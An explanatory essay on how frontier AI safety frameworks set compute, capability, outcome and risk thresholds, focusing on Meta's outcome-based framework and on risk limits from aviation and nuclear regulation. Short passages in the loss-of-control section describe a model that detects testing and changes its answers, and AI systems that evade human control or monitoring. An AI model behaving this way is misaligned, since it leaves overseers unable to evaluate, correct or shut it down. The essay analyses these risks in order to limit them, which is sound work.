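# Choosing thresholds for frontier AI safety frameworks: capability, risk, compute and outcomes

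## What a threshold does, and the four kinds

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it will identify, test for and limit the most severe risks of its strongest models. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Most frameworks cover a few dangers: attacks on computer systems, models that act on their own in ways people cannot control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models.

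Thresholds are the core of a framework. A threshold is a line set in advance that calls for a stated action when a model crosses it: more testing, stronger safeguards, or a halt. Safeguards are measures that lower risk, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or limiting who may use it. Because the harm a framework is meant to prevent lies in the future, a developer cannot measure it when deciding whether to act and has to base the threshold on some other quantity. A threshold's usefulness depends heavily on how closely that quantity tracks the harm.

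### The if-then form

A flood plan works in the same way. A town decides in the dry season that if the gauge at the bridge reads four metres, crews will close the flood gates and clear the streets by the water. The plan contains a condition, a way of checking it and an action, all settled in advance.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes the AI version in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development if necessary to put them in place. His example is a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, with a substantial chance of success. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get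 such advice. The developer may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights need protection too because anyone who holds them may be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

One reason to settle this before the model exists is that safeguards against weapons misuse or theft are slow to build. Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, described the protections it would need for models that could help people make such weapons. The company switched those protections on in May 2025, about twenty months later. Anthropic (2026) says the policy prompted it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. This is the company's judgement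 of its own policy, and we can't know what would have happened without it, but the interval gives some idea of how early the work has to begin.

Another reason is accountability, since employees, governments and critics can hold a company to a threshold only if they know where it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against risk-management practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found wording so vague that a reader could hardly predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its commitments. A company that adopted the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54%, triple the median.

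*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company that has spent heavily on a model has strong incentives to find its risks acceptable once the results are in. A limit set beforehand prevents the company from adjusting the limit to fit the results, but it shifts the pressure to the risk estimate, which the company can still make too low. The paper acknowledges this, and the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) lists the same danger, whether the underestimate is deliberate or not.

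A company can also rewrite the limit. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The biggest changes came in February 2026. The company still names capability thresholds, but it now presents the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. A limit set in advance therefore makes a convenient decision harder but not impossible, because the company has to amend a public, dated text to change course.

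### From the first policies to Seoul

The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals, which had been advising several organisations on what it called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published the first company policy on 19 September 2023 and acknowledged ARC Evals as its inspiration. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general scheme, in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle with its present protections and under what conditions it would have to stop until those protections improve. Part of the appeal was political, because people who expected catastrophe soon and people who thought the worry premature could accept the same policy. Its most burdensome measures apply only if the dangerous capability appears. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

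On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework that set thresholds before the next summit, in France in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, defines a threshold as the point at which severe risks from a model or system, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".

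The words "unless adequately mitigated" mean that a company has to make two judgements. It first assesses the danger the model would pose without safeguards, then the residual risk, which is the risk left once safeguards are in place. It may develop the model further or deploy it only if it judges that the residual risk stays below the threshold. Many frameworks set a separate threshold for each judgement, one on capability and one on deployment. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards would suffice.

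The text does not define what counts as intolerable. Each company has to explain how it chose its thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. A closing note also allows thresholds based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting of deployment or "other relevant risk factors", provided that someone can assess whether a model has breached them. The text does not mention training compute by name. Four more companies signed later, and in November 2025 *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty signatories had still not published a framework.

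### Four things to measure

The classification used here comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief of February 2025. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its brief distinguishes four kinds of threshold:

- A compute threshold is a line on the amount of computation that goes into training a model, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic.
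- A capability threshold is a line on what a model can do, or help a person do, before safeguards enter the reckoning. The brief's example is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.
- With an outcome-based threshold, the developer names harmful outcomes and the scenarios that lead to them, and then assesses how far the model would make those scenarios possible when nothing else does.
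- A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood of harm together with its severity, in deaths, say, or in economic damage.

Companies do not use these names consistently. OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term "risk thresholds" for capability thresholds that contained no probabilities, as Koessler and colleagues observed. Meta, whose framework is the main example of the outcome-based kind, labels its levels moderate, high and critical "risk". The safest way to classify a threshold is by what the developer would have to measure to know that a model had crossed it.

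### The chain from compute to harm

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what one cares about. The gauge at the bridge is a proxy for flooded houses. Rainfall in the hills is a looser proxy, but the town can read it a day earlier. Similarly, Koessler and colleagues treat training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, and capabilities as a proxy for risk. The Forum's brief describes outcome-based thresholds as a conceptual link between capability and risk.

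| Quantity | How a developer obtains it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A count of operations, available as a forecast before training begins | How much ability the training produced |
| Capability | Tests on the model, during or after training | Who would misuse it, with what means, and how well prepared society is |
| Enabled outcome | An assessment of a whole scenario with the model in it | How many people would try, and how often they would succeed |
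| Likelihood and severity of harm | Models of the paths to harm, incident data, expert judgement | Nothing in principle, but the estimates are unreliable |

Going down the table, each kind of threshold is closer to harm and harder to measure. The top two rows describe only the model, which the developer has. The bottom two also describe the world, and no single party knows enough about both. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on hostile groups and weak points in society's defences.

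Compute and capability thresholds can be too strict or too lax. A compute threshold can miss a small model with dangerous abilities and lead evaluators to examine large models that are harmless. A capability threshold can be stricter than the danger warrants, for example if the people who would misuse the model have no access to it. It can also be too lax if it was set without considering how people will use the system after release. These mistakes can't be found from the compute count or test result alone, so someone has to assess the later steps in the chain from compute to capability, risk and outcomes.

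In the middle of the chain, saying that a model *enables* something means that people could not do it, or not so well, without the model. The situation without the model is the baseline. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with a stated alternative, such as a search engine. Suppose 5 of 100 novices can complete a difficult laboratory procedure with a search engine and textbooks, and 15 of another 100 can when they also have the model. The uplift is ten percentage points. The ideal test, as the Carnegie Endowment primer describes it, would have both groups try to produce and release an actual weapon. Nobody can run that test, so evaluators use harmless substitutes and easier tasks.

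The size of the uplift depends on the baseline. OpenAI's framework compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Amazon's requires a material uplift beyond existing tools and publicly available research, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A new model that is only slightly better than models already released could show a large uplift against the first baseline and almost none against the second.

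### The order of justification

A developer meets these quantities from the top of the table down. It plans a training run, trains the model, tests it, and only then can say much about harm. The thresholds are justified in the reverse order. A compute threshold makes sense only if models above it are more likely to have dangerous capabilities. A capability threshold makes sense only if the capability makes some terrible outcome possible, and how far to go in preventing that outcome depends on how likely and how bad it is. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers set capability thresholds by first stating how much risk is acceptable, then mapping the paths from capabilities to harm, and then looking for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. The sections below follow this order of justification, from outcomes back to compute.

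Most companies started with capability thresholds, which nine of the twelve published frameworks contain by METR's count. The Forum defends the practice as a compromise, since capabilities are more closely linked to harm than compute is and are easier to measure than risk. That is reasonable, but it does not explain why a threshold should sit at one level of capability rather than another. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, still found that many frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to their possible real-world effects.

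Legislators have since followed the companies in starting from capabilities. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for signatories to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities and allows them to add risk estimates. Neither requires developers to state a probability of harm.

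## Naming the outcomes to prevent

Meta has built its whole framework on outcome-based thresholds, starting from the events it wants to prevent. Meta (2025) published the first version, the *Frontier AI Framework*, that February. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026 and is the one in force in late 2026.

### From outcome to level

In the first version, Meta starts from a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. It then writes one or more threat scenarios, which briefly describe who would do what to cause the outcome. For each scenario, it lists the enabling capabilities that a model would need. For the weapons outcome, these include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and the ability to explain technical material to a layperson. Finally, Meta tests whether the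 model would "uniquely enable" the scenario. A model does so if it is "an essential controlling factor", meaning the scenario would not occur without this particular model.

A scenario doesn't have to cover the whole path to a catastrophe. Meta chose scenarios that describe an essential part of the path, reasoning that if a model can't get anyone past that part, it can't enable the catastrophe. This saves a lot of testing, but a model that gets people past one barrier may not get them past the others. If a model uniquely enabled a scenario, Meta would therefore pause development and look for further barriers. If it found one, it would add it to the framework as a new scenario and classify the model again, possibly one level lower. The logic is sound, but it also allowed Meta to redraw the threshold after a model had crossed it, which setting thresholds in advance is supposed to prevent.

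Both versions sort models into three levels:

| Level | First version (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift towards any scenario. Release. | The model could not substantially contribute to any scenario. Deploy. |
| High | Significant uplift, but the model does not enable any scenario. Do not release; reduce the risk to Moderate. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy only with safeguards that bring the risk down to Moderate. |
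| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and safeguards cannot remove the risk in the planned deployment. Stop development. | Further development could itself substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and safeguards cannot remove the risk. Continue only once safeguards bring the risk down to Moderate. |

The first version of Meta's framework contains no figure for "significant uplift". Meta explained in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not yet good enough to provide one, so experts would deliberate and senior managers would approve the result.

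### One entry, line by line

The first cyber entry of 2025 concerns a break-in at a company with good defences. Meta filled in three lines for it.

The outcome is an "automated end-to-end compromise" of a corporate network protected by best practice. "End-to-end" means the AI system carries out every stage, so a model that writes the deceptive email but leaves the rest to a criminal would not count. Meta's examples of best practice are a fully patched network, where the company has fixed every known software flaw, and multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. An attack on a hospital with unpatched software would therefore not count either, however much damage it could do.

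In the threat scenario, the attackers want a ransom or all of the company's critical intellectual property. They get into the network, find the sensitive data, gain higher privileges, move from machine to machine and carry the data out. They do this either for much less than such services cost on the black market or in a short time. The black market is the baseline because criminals can already hire people there to break into companies, so the model matters only if it makes the job cheaper or faster.

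The enabling capability is solving complex capture-the-flag challenges as reliably as a professional. In these exercises, a player breaks into a prepared computer system to find a hidden string of text.

Each line is easier to test than the one above it and further from any harm. None of the three mentions deaths or a sum of money. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the first version, judged the bar for the cyber outcomes to be very high, and the wording supports this. An attack could cost billions and still not count under this entry if the companies it hit were poorly defended or if a person steered one or two of the steps.

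Meta rewrote the entry in version 2. The outcome is now a substantially lower barrier, or lower cost, to a cyberattack that causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". The victim only has to have the security practices typical of its kind, so the entry now covers the hospital. The model only has to contribute substantially to the break-in. Meta now compares the cost and time of the attack with what is feasible without frontier AI, instead of with black-market prices.

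Under Version 2, Meta begins testing with simple capture-the-flag challenges and counts a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that scores below 75% in every category stays at the lowest level. The test is sensitive, since a model that solves a challenge on only 13% of independent attempts has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). Meta provisionally treats a model that reaches 75% in any category as High and will not deploy it until it has gone through harder tests. In one of these, the model must break into a network of many machines and get from first entry to final objective without setting off the standard alarms.

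Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) shows how Meta applied the scheme to a model released that July. On the first attempt, the model solved 92.9% of the tasks in Cybench, a public set of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. It scored 0.8% and 0.5% on two much harder benchmarks, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench. Meta concluded that it could not rule out the High level for the model without safeguards. It added safeguards, judged the residual risk "moderate or lower", and released the model.

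### What version 2 changed

The most important change is that Meta's main test now uses "substantially contribute" instead of "uniquely enable". Meta defines a substantial contribution as being "a material factor" in the outcome. One of the two routes to Critical still uses "uniquely enable", but even there Meta has dropped the sentence about a scenario that would not occur without this particular model, while keeping "essential controlling factor".

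The actions sound softer in the 2026 version. According to Meta's change log, the action for Critical went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for High from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The substance changed less than these labels suggest, because the 2025 version also let Meta continue once it had found adequate safeguards. But Meta now expects to release a High model with protections, whereas in 2025 such a model stayed inside the company by default unless Meta could bring it down a level.

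Meta's releases fit that description. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* rated the original Muse Spark as likely High for chemical and biological capabilities before safeguards. Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta again could not rule out High for chemical and biological misuse, this time for Muse Wonder, and again assessed the remaining risk as moderate or lower. Under the easier test, Meta's current models do reach the threshold. The decision to release then depends on how well the safeguards work, which Meta measures partly by refusals. Meta gives an example of an acceptable result on BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could help someone develop biological weapons. The deployed system should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the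 time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical collection of attacks designed to get round its training. The 40% figure is low for an outcome described as catastrophic, although Meta treats it as illustrative and says it may ask for more. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 97.7% on BioTIER without such attacks.

### Where the list comes from

Threat modelling is the structured study of how a particular harm could come about. The analyst can start at either end.

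An analyst working backwards starts with the catastrophe and asks what must have happened just before it. Suppose thieves have stolen a company's most valuable designs. To copy the files out of the network, they first had to reach the server that held them. They got there from another machine, which they had entered with a stolen password. At each step the analyst asks who can do this today, what stops everyone else, and whether a model would remove the obstacle. The step that stops most people is the bottleneck, and it is the one most worth testing. One of the harder cyber tests in version 2 is whether a model can automate any step that threat modelling has identified as a current bottleneck. Meta uses the same reasoning to keep nuclear weapons off its main list for now, because would-be builders are held back more by a lack of materials than by a lack of the expert knowledge a model could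 supply.

Developers can work forwards from a new model capability to what a malicious or careless person might do with it. Meta promises to do this for models with new capabilities. Its workshops include outside specialists where relevant and government officials for certain risks. If participants identify a new outcome or scenario, Meta designs a test for it. Incidents, near misses and user feedback can also reveal outcomes to prevent.

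The backward method focuses on events that matter but finds only catastrophes that someone has already thought of. The forward method can find unexpected threats, but it also finds many harmless uses. Developers who prefer capability thresholds also have to name the outcomes they want to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes such thresholds as identifying capabilities relevant to a threat scenario.

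Meta then keeps only the outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. An outcome is net new if people could not bring it about today with existing tools at that scale, at that cost, or with that level of skill.

Two of these criteria exclude more than their names suggest. Meta counts an outcome as plausible only if it can trace a causal path to it and simulate at least one scenario along that path. This can exclude plausible dangers that nobody has worked out how to simulate. The last criterion excludes harm that builds up slowly, which Meta acknowledges can be serious and assigns to other safety processes. Yet the risks Meta lists for further research include people gradually losing the ability to oversee AI systems as they rely more on those systems and their own skills fade. This loss could become irreversible well before anyone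 could identify when it happened.

For loss of control, a domain new in version 2, Meta departs from the usual method. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that have the potential for significant real-world impact, and having no feasible way to regain that ability. It names two failures that many different paths would have to pass through: losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor its behaviour afterwards. A model that recognises when it is being tested and changes its answers would contribute to the first. Meta does not try to list the disasters that loss of control might cause, many of which it considers unforeseeable. Neither failure is itself a catastrophe, so in this domain Meta has moved a step away from naming harms and towards naming capabilities.

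### How severe an outcome must be

Meta calls an outcome catastrophic if its effects are large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. It gives no number, though some governments and companies do.

California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident to which a frontier model materially contributes. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the bar for severe harm much higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage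 in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The British government's National Risk Register, which ranks emergencies of all kinds, scores impact on a five-point scale and gives the top score for deaths to emergencies that kill more than 1,000 people.

| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property |
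| UK National Risk Register, top score | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds |
| OpenAI (2025), "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Meta (2026), "catastrophic outcome" | "Large-scale casualties" in the cyber entries | "Significant financial loss" in the cyber entries |

The 2017 NotPetya attack shows how wide the gaps between these figures are. The malware spread from Ukraine through the networks of shipping, drug and food companies, and the White House put the damage at about ten billion dollars. If an AI system acting alone repeated the attack, the damage would be about ten times California's figure, provided a court counted it as property loss. It would fall just short of the British top score and reach at most a tenth of what OpenAI's definition requires. A developer that used OpenAI's figure to choose which scenarios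 to study could leave out such an attack. Using California's figure would give it many more scenarios to examine and less time for the worst of them.

Anthropic has declined to adopt a statutory number for its own policy. One argument for this is that no test of a model measures deaths or dollars. An evaluator who finds that a model makes break-ins cheaper cannot tell whether the resulting attack would cause 900 million dollars in damage or 1.1 billion. A number is still useful earlier, when the developer chooses which outcomes to study. Precision matters less at that stage, and an order of magnitude is enough to show outsiders what the developer has left out. A phrase like "significant financial loss" lets the developer decide which outcomes to include after it has seen the model.

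### How well a named outcome stands in for harm

Meta argued for this approach mainly because capabilities change with the technology, while the events people want to prevent stay much the same. The two versions, fourteen months apart, provide a small test of this. Meta kept the three chemical and biological outcomes almost word for word, adding chemical weapons to one of them, but rewrote all three cyber outcomes. The old entry on corporate networks described something an AI system does, as a capability threshold would, while the new one names casualties and losses. The entries that already named a real-world change lasted best, which supports Meta's argument, though fourteen months is a short time.

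Outcome-based thresholds also deal better with skills that have both good and bad uses. The ability to find a flaw in software helps attackers exploit it and defenders repair it, as the Frontier Model Forum points out in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A threshold based on that ability alone would apply even to a model that mostly helped defenders. An outcome-based threshold also requires the developer to consider who would have access to the model and what defences they would face, so the same model can be assigned a higher level if the company publishes its weights than if it keeps them closed.

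Muse Spark 1.1 shows how hard it is to use this advantage in practice. On those two benchmarks, the model excelled at exercises and failed at nearly everything harder, yet Meta still could not rule out High. To accept a skill, a developer has to show that the scenario remains out of reach, and evidence for that is often scarcer than evidence of the skill. Meta's caution was reasonable, but it meant that the decision depended largely on a capability test, even though the framework is outcome-based.

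A list of outcomes covers only those its writers thought of, as Meta acknowledges in a footnote on "unknown unknowns". Meta says it will keep running threat-modelling exercises and revise its framework at least once a year. It can also classify a model as Critical if deployment would bring new catastrophic risks that current methods cannot characterise or bound. These measures help only if somebody notices the new danger in time. The approach to loss of control is less exposed to this problem, because a failure of monitoring matters whatever the system goes on to do. Outsiders might also find gaps, but Meta understandably withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios, which could help someone cause a catastrophe.

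The wording "uniquely enable" had a different flaw. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and each model could walk a novice through the same attack. Each company can truthfully say that the attack would happen without its model because the other model exists, so neither model crosses the line. This problem had arisen in practice by July 2026. In Meta's own comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 26.0% of CyScenarioBench and 14.8% of ExploitGym, while Muse Spark 1.1 solved 0.5% and 0.8%. It would have been very hard to argue that any cyberattack depended on Muse Spark 1.1 in particular.

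A defender of the original wording can answer that withholding a model prevents little harm if criminals can use an equally good one. This argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available, is persuasive for a single release. But if companies apply it to every release in turn, the total risk can rise without any one company crossing a threshold.

Version 2 partly addresses the problem. Under it, several models can each contribute substantially to the same scenario. Meta has also amended the net new criterion so that "existing tools" no longer include general-purpose AI, which means that a rival's model cannot stop an outcome from counting as net new. SB 53 has a similar rule, exempting information that the public can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model).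 But Meta has not made the same change to its definition of an uplift study, which still gives the comparison group "existing AI models" along with textbooks and the internet. An outcome can therefore qualify for the list because people could not achieve it without AI, while a study of the next model finds almost no uplift because the comparison group could use earlier models.

The new test is also vaguer than the old one. "A material factor" has no lower limit, so two careful evaluators could disagree about whether a model that saves an attacker a week has contributed materially. The vagueness is probably worth accepting, since a precise test that no model can meet offers no protection.

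Neither wording accounts for frequency. Meta promises to study the motives, money and skill of likely attackers once a model reaches its cyber threshold, but none of its levels depends on how many people would attempt an attack. A model is put at the same level whether one group might attempt a scenario in a century or fifty groups would attempt it this year.

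## Setting a limit on likelihood and severity

A risk threshold covers the likelihood of harm, which Meta's levels leave out. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a limit, in percentage points, on how much an AI system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals use it to cause a given amount of economic damage. To write such a rule, a developer has to choose a type of harm, an amount, a probability and a period of time. It also has to decide how to trade off probability against amount, using either a cap on expected harm or a curve.

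### A cap or a curve

The cap is simpler. The developer lists the harmful events that could happen in a year, multiplies the probability of each by the number of deaths it would cause, and adds up the results. If p is the probability of an event and h its death toll, the rule is

p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + … ≤ L

where L is the average number of deaths a year that society will accept.

A curve gives a separate limit for each size of accident. For every number of deaths N, it shows the highest tolerable yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N people or more. A simple version has the form

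F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ

The constant C sets how strict the curve is overall, and the exponent a sets how fast the tolerable frequency falls as accidents get bigger.

Suppose Model A creates a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, while Model B creates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a million. Both models have an expected toll of ten deaths a year (0.01 × 1,000 and 0.00001 × 1,000,000), so a cap on expected harm would either permit both or forbid both.

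Suppose a regulator draws a curve that just permits Model A. If a = 1, the limit for a million deaths is a thousand times lower than the limit for 1,000 deaths, or 1 in 100,000, so the curve just permits Model B as well. If a = 2, the limit for a million deaths is a million times lower, or 1 in 100 million, and Model B exceeds that limit by a factor of 1,000. The curve permits Model A and rules out Model B only if a is above 1, which gives extra weight to large accidents.

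The Dutch nuclear regulator uses an exponent of 2, according to Koessler and colleagues. It tolerates a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Both imaginary models would far exceed these limits.

Regulators disagree about whether large accidents deserve the extra weight, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has issued conflicting guidance. Its *COMAH Safety Reports*, written for sites that hold dangerous chemicals, endorsed the view that decisions about the cost of safety should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors to use expected deaths, because recent research had questioned the use of a mathematical penalty for an accident's size.

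The case against the penalty is that a death in a large accident matters no more than a death in a small one. Supporters can answer that a society can recover from some losses but not others. This argument is stronger for frontier AI than for a chemical plant, since some of the harms that worry developers could be irreversible. However, a steep curve makes the decision depend on the least reliable numbers. Nobody can currently tell a 1 in 100,000 chance of an AI catastrophe from a 1 in 100 million chance, and with an exponent of 2, whether the developer may release Model B depends on that difference.

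### Limits in other industries

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failures in large passenger aircraft by severity and gives each class its own limit. The figures below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Class of failure | Effect on people other than the crew | Highest tolerable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
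| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last figure comes from a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing the target equally among them gives each one a limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour.

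No manufacturer can confirm that figure by observing aircraft in flight, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead measure the failure rates of individual parts and combine them in a model of how the parts fail together. The FAA treats meeting the numerical limits as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. With rare exceptions, it also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be.

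The FAA considers it infeasible at present to quantify the probability of errors by flight or maintenance crews. It also exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from its probability limits, because an evacuation can come about in too many ways to calculate the probability. It requires particular design features or reliability tests for that equipment instead. An AI developer does something similar when it requires specified safeguards once a model has a certain capability.

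British nuclear regulation sets two limits on the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulator considers a risk above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

HSE divided risks at chemical sites into the same three regions. In the top region, the operator had to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. In the middle, it had to adopt any reasonable safety measure unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE expected operators to follow established good practice whatever the estimated risk, and in the bottom region that was usually enough. Its policy was also not to force a site to reduce risks solely because an accident could kill many people at once.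 The numbers mostly determined how much further work an operator had to do and how thoroughly it had to justify its decisions.

The existing limits that an AI developer could copy vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, under which a probability above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable. A Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations is 1 in a billion a year, which is 100,000 times stricter.

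The developer would also have to decide what the limit applies to. American rocket launches once had three separate limits of 30 in a million, one each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total hardly changed, but applying the new figure to each danger separately would have tripled the permitted risk.

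The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If each of 20 models is allowed a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the yearly chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe can reach about 1 in 500. The period that the limit covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit covering harm within 12 months would fit the business year but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

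### Using the limit directly or indirectly

In most industries, companies use risk thresholds directly. They estimate the risk of an activity and compare it with the limit. If the estimate is too high, they add safeguards and estimate again. Koessler and colleagues accept some direct use for AI, but mainly recommend using risk thresholds indirectly, to work out where to set capability thresholds. They found a precedent in the American nuclear regulator, which uses its safety goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements.

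They start from the claim that risk is what society cares about. Capability thresholds set without considering risk may allow much more danger in one area than in another. For example, a developer might require expensive safeguards against a cyberattack expected to kill one person a year while tolerating a biological risk expected to kill fifty. Measuring both risks in expected deaths makes this mismatch visible. A risk threshold also leaves the choice of safeguards open, so a company can adopt better ones as researchers invent them.

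Because they consider estimates of AI risk much less reliable than tests of what a model can do, Koessler and colleagues conclude that capability thresholds should drive most decisions for now, and that risk thresholds should play a larger part as estimates improve. Even when risk thresholds are used only to help set capability thresholds, they want them to inform the choice without settling it. A company could keep a capability threshold that looks too lax given its risk estimates if it had good reason to distrust those estimates, or if the capability brought large benefits. When a company uses a risk threshold directly, crossing it could trigger further tests or a notice to the board or a regulator, instead of an automatic ban.

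Unreliable risk estimates alone don't justify the conclusion, because indirect use depends on them too. To find the level of biological skill at which risk passes a limit, a developer has to estimate the risk at each level of skill. If those estimates are wrong by a factor of a thousand, the capability threshold will be in the wrong place, and testing the model precisely will not correct it.

A better reason to prefer indirect use is that the developer can make the estimates before any particular model is waiting for release, while outsiders have time to challenge them. At release, the developer then has to establish only what the model can do, which is easier for others to check. However, the estimates may be out of date by then. This is partly why Koessler and colleagues want some direct use, as a check on capability thresholds that were set at the wrong level.

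### How far to trust the estimates

The most common objection to risk thresholds is that there have been too few AI disasters to learn from. Koessler and colleagues agree that this is the main limitation, because developers must then rely on risk models and expert judgement. Aviation shows that a regulator can still limit the likelihood of an event too rare to observe if engineers can measure the steps leading to it. AI developers can measure some of these steps, such as how often a model answers a dangerous request, but they know far less about how many people would try to cause a catastrophe and how many would succeed. The objection should weaken as developers gather records of near misses and small-scale harm, and as methods for estimating AI risk, the subject of the next section, improve.

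Intelligent attackers make the likelihood of harm hard to estimate, even with more data. Suppose a safeguard lets through one harmful request in 1,000. A single request will almost certainly fail, but an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Attackers also undermine the usual method of multiplying failure rates, which assumes that failures are independent. Two independent valves that each fail once in 1,000 uses will fail together once in a million, but the same trick may defeat two safeguards against misuse, and attackers will look for one that does.

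The FAA will not put a probability on mistakes by trained crews who want the flight to succeed, so a strict numerical limit on risks that depend on hostile strangers would be very hard to apply. This objection supports Koessler and colleagues' reluctance to let risk estimates settle a release decision. But it also counts against using the estimates indirectly to set capability thresholds, because those thresholds rest on assumptions about attackers. If attackers become more numerous or more skilled, a threshold will be too lax even if the model's test results stay the same.

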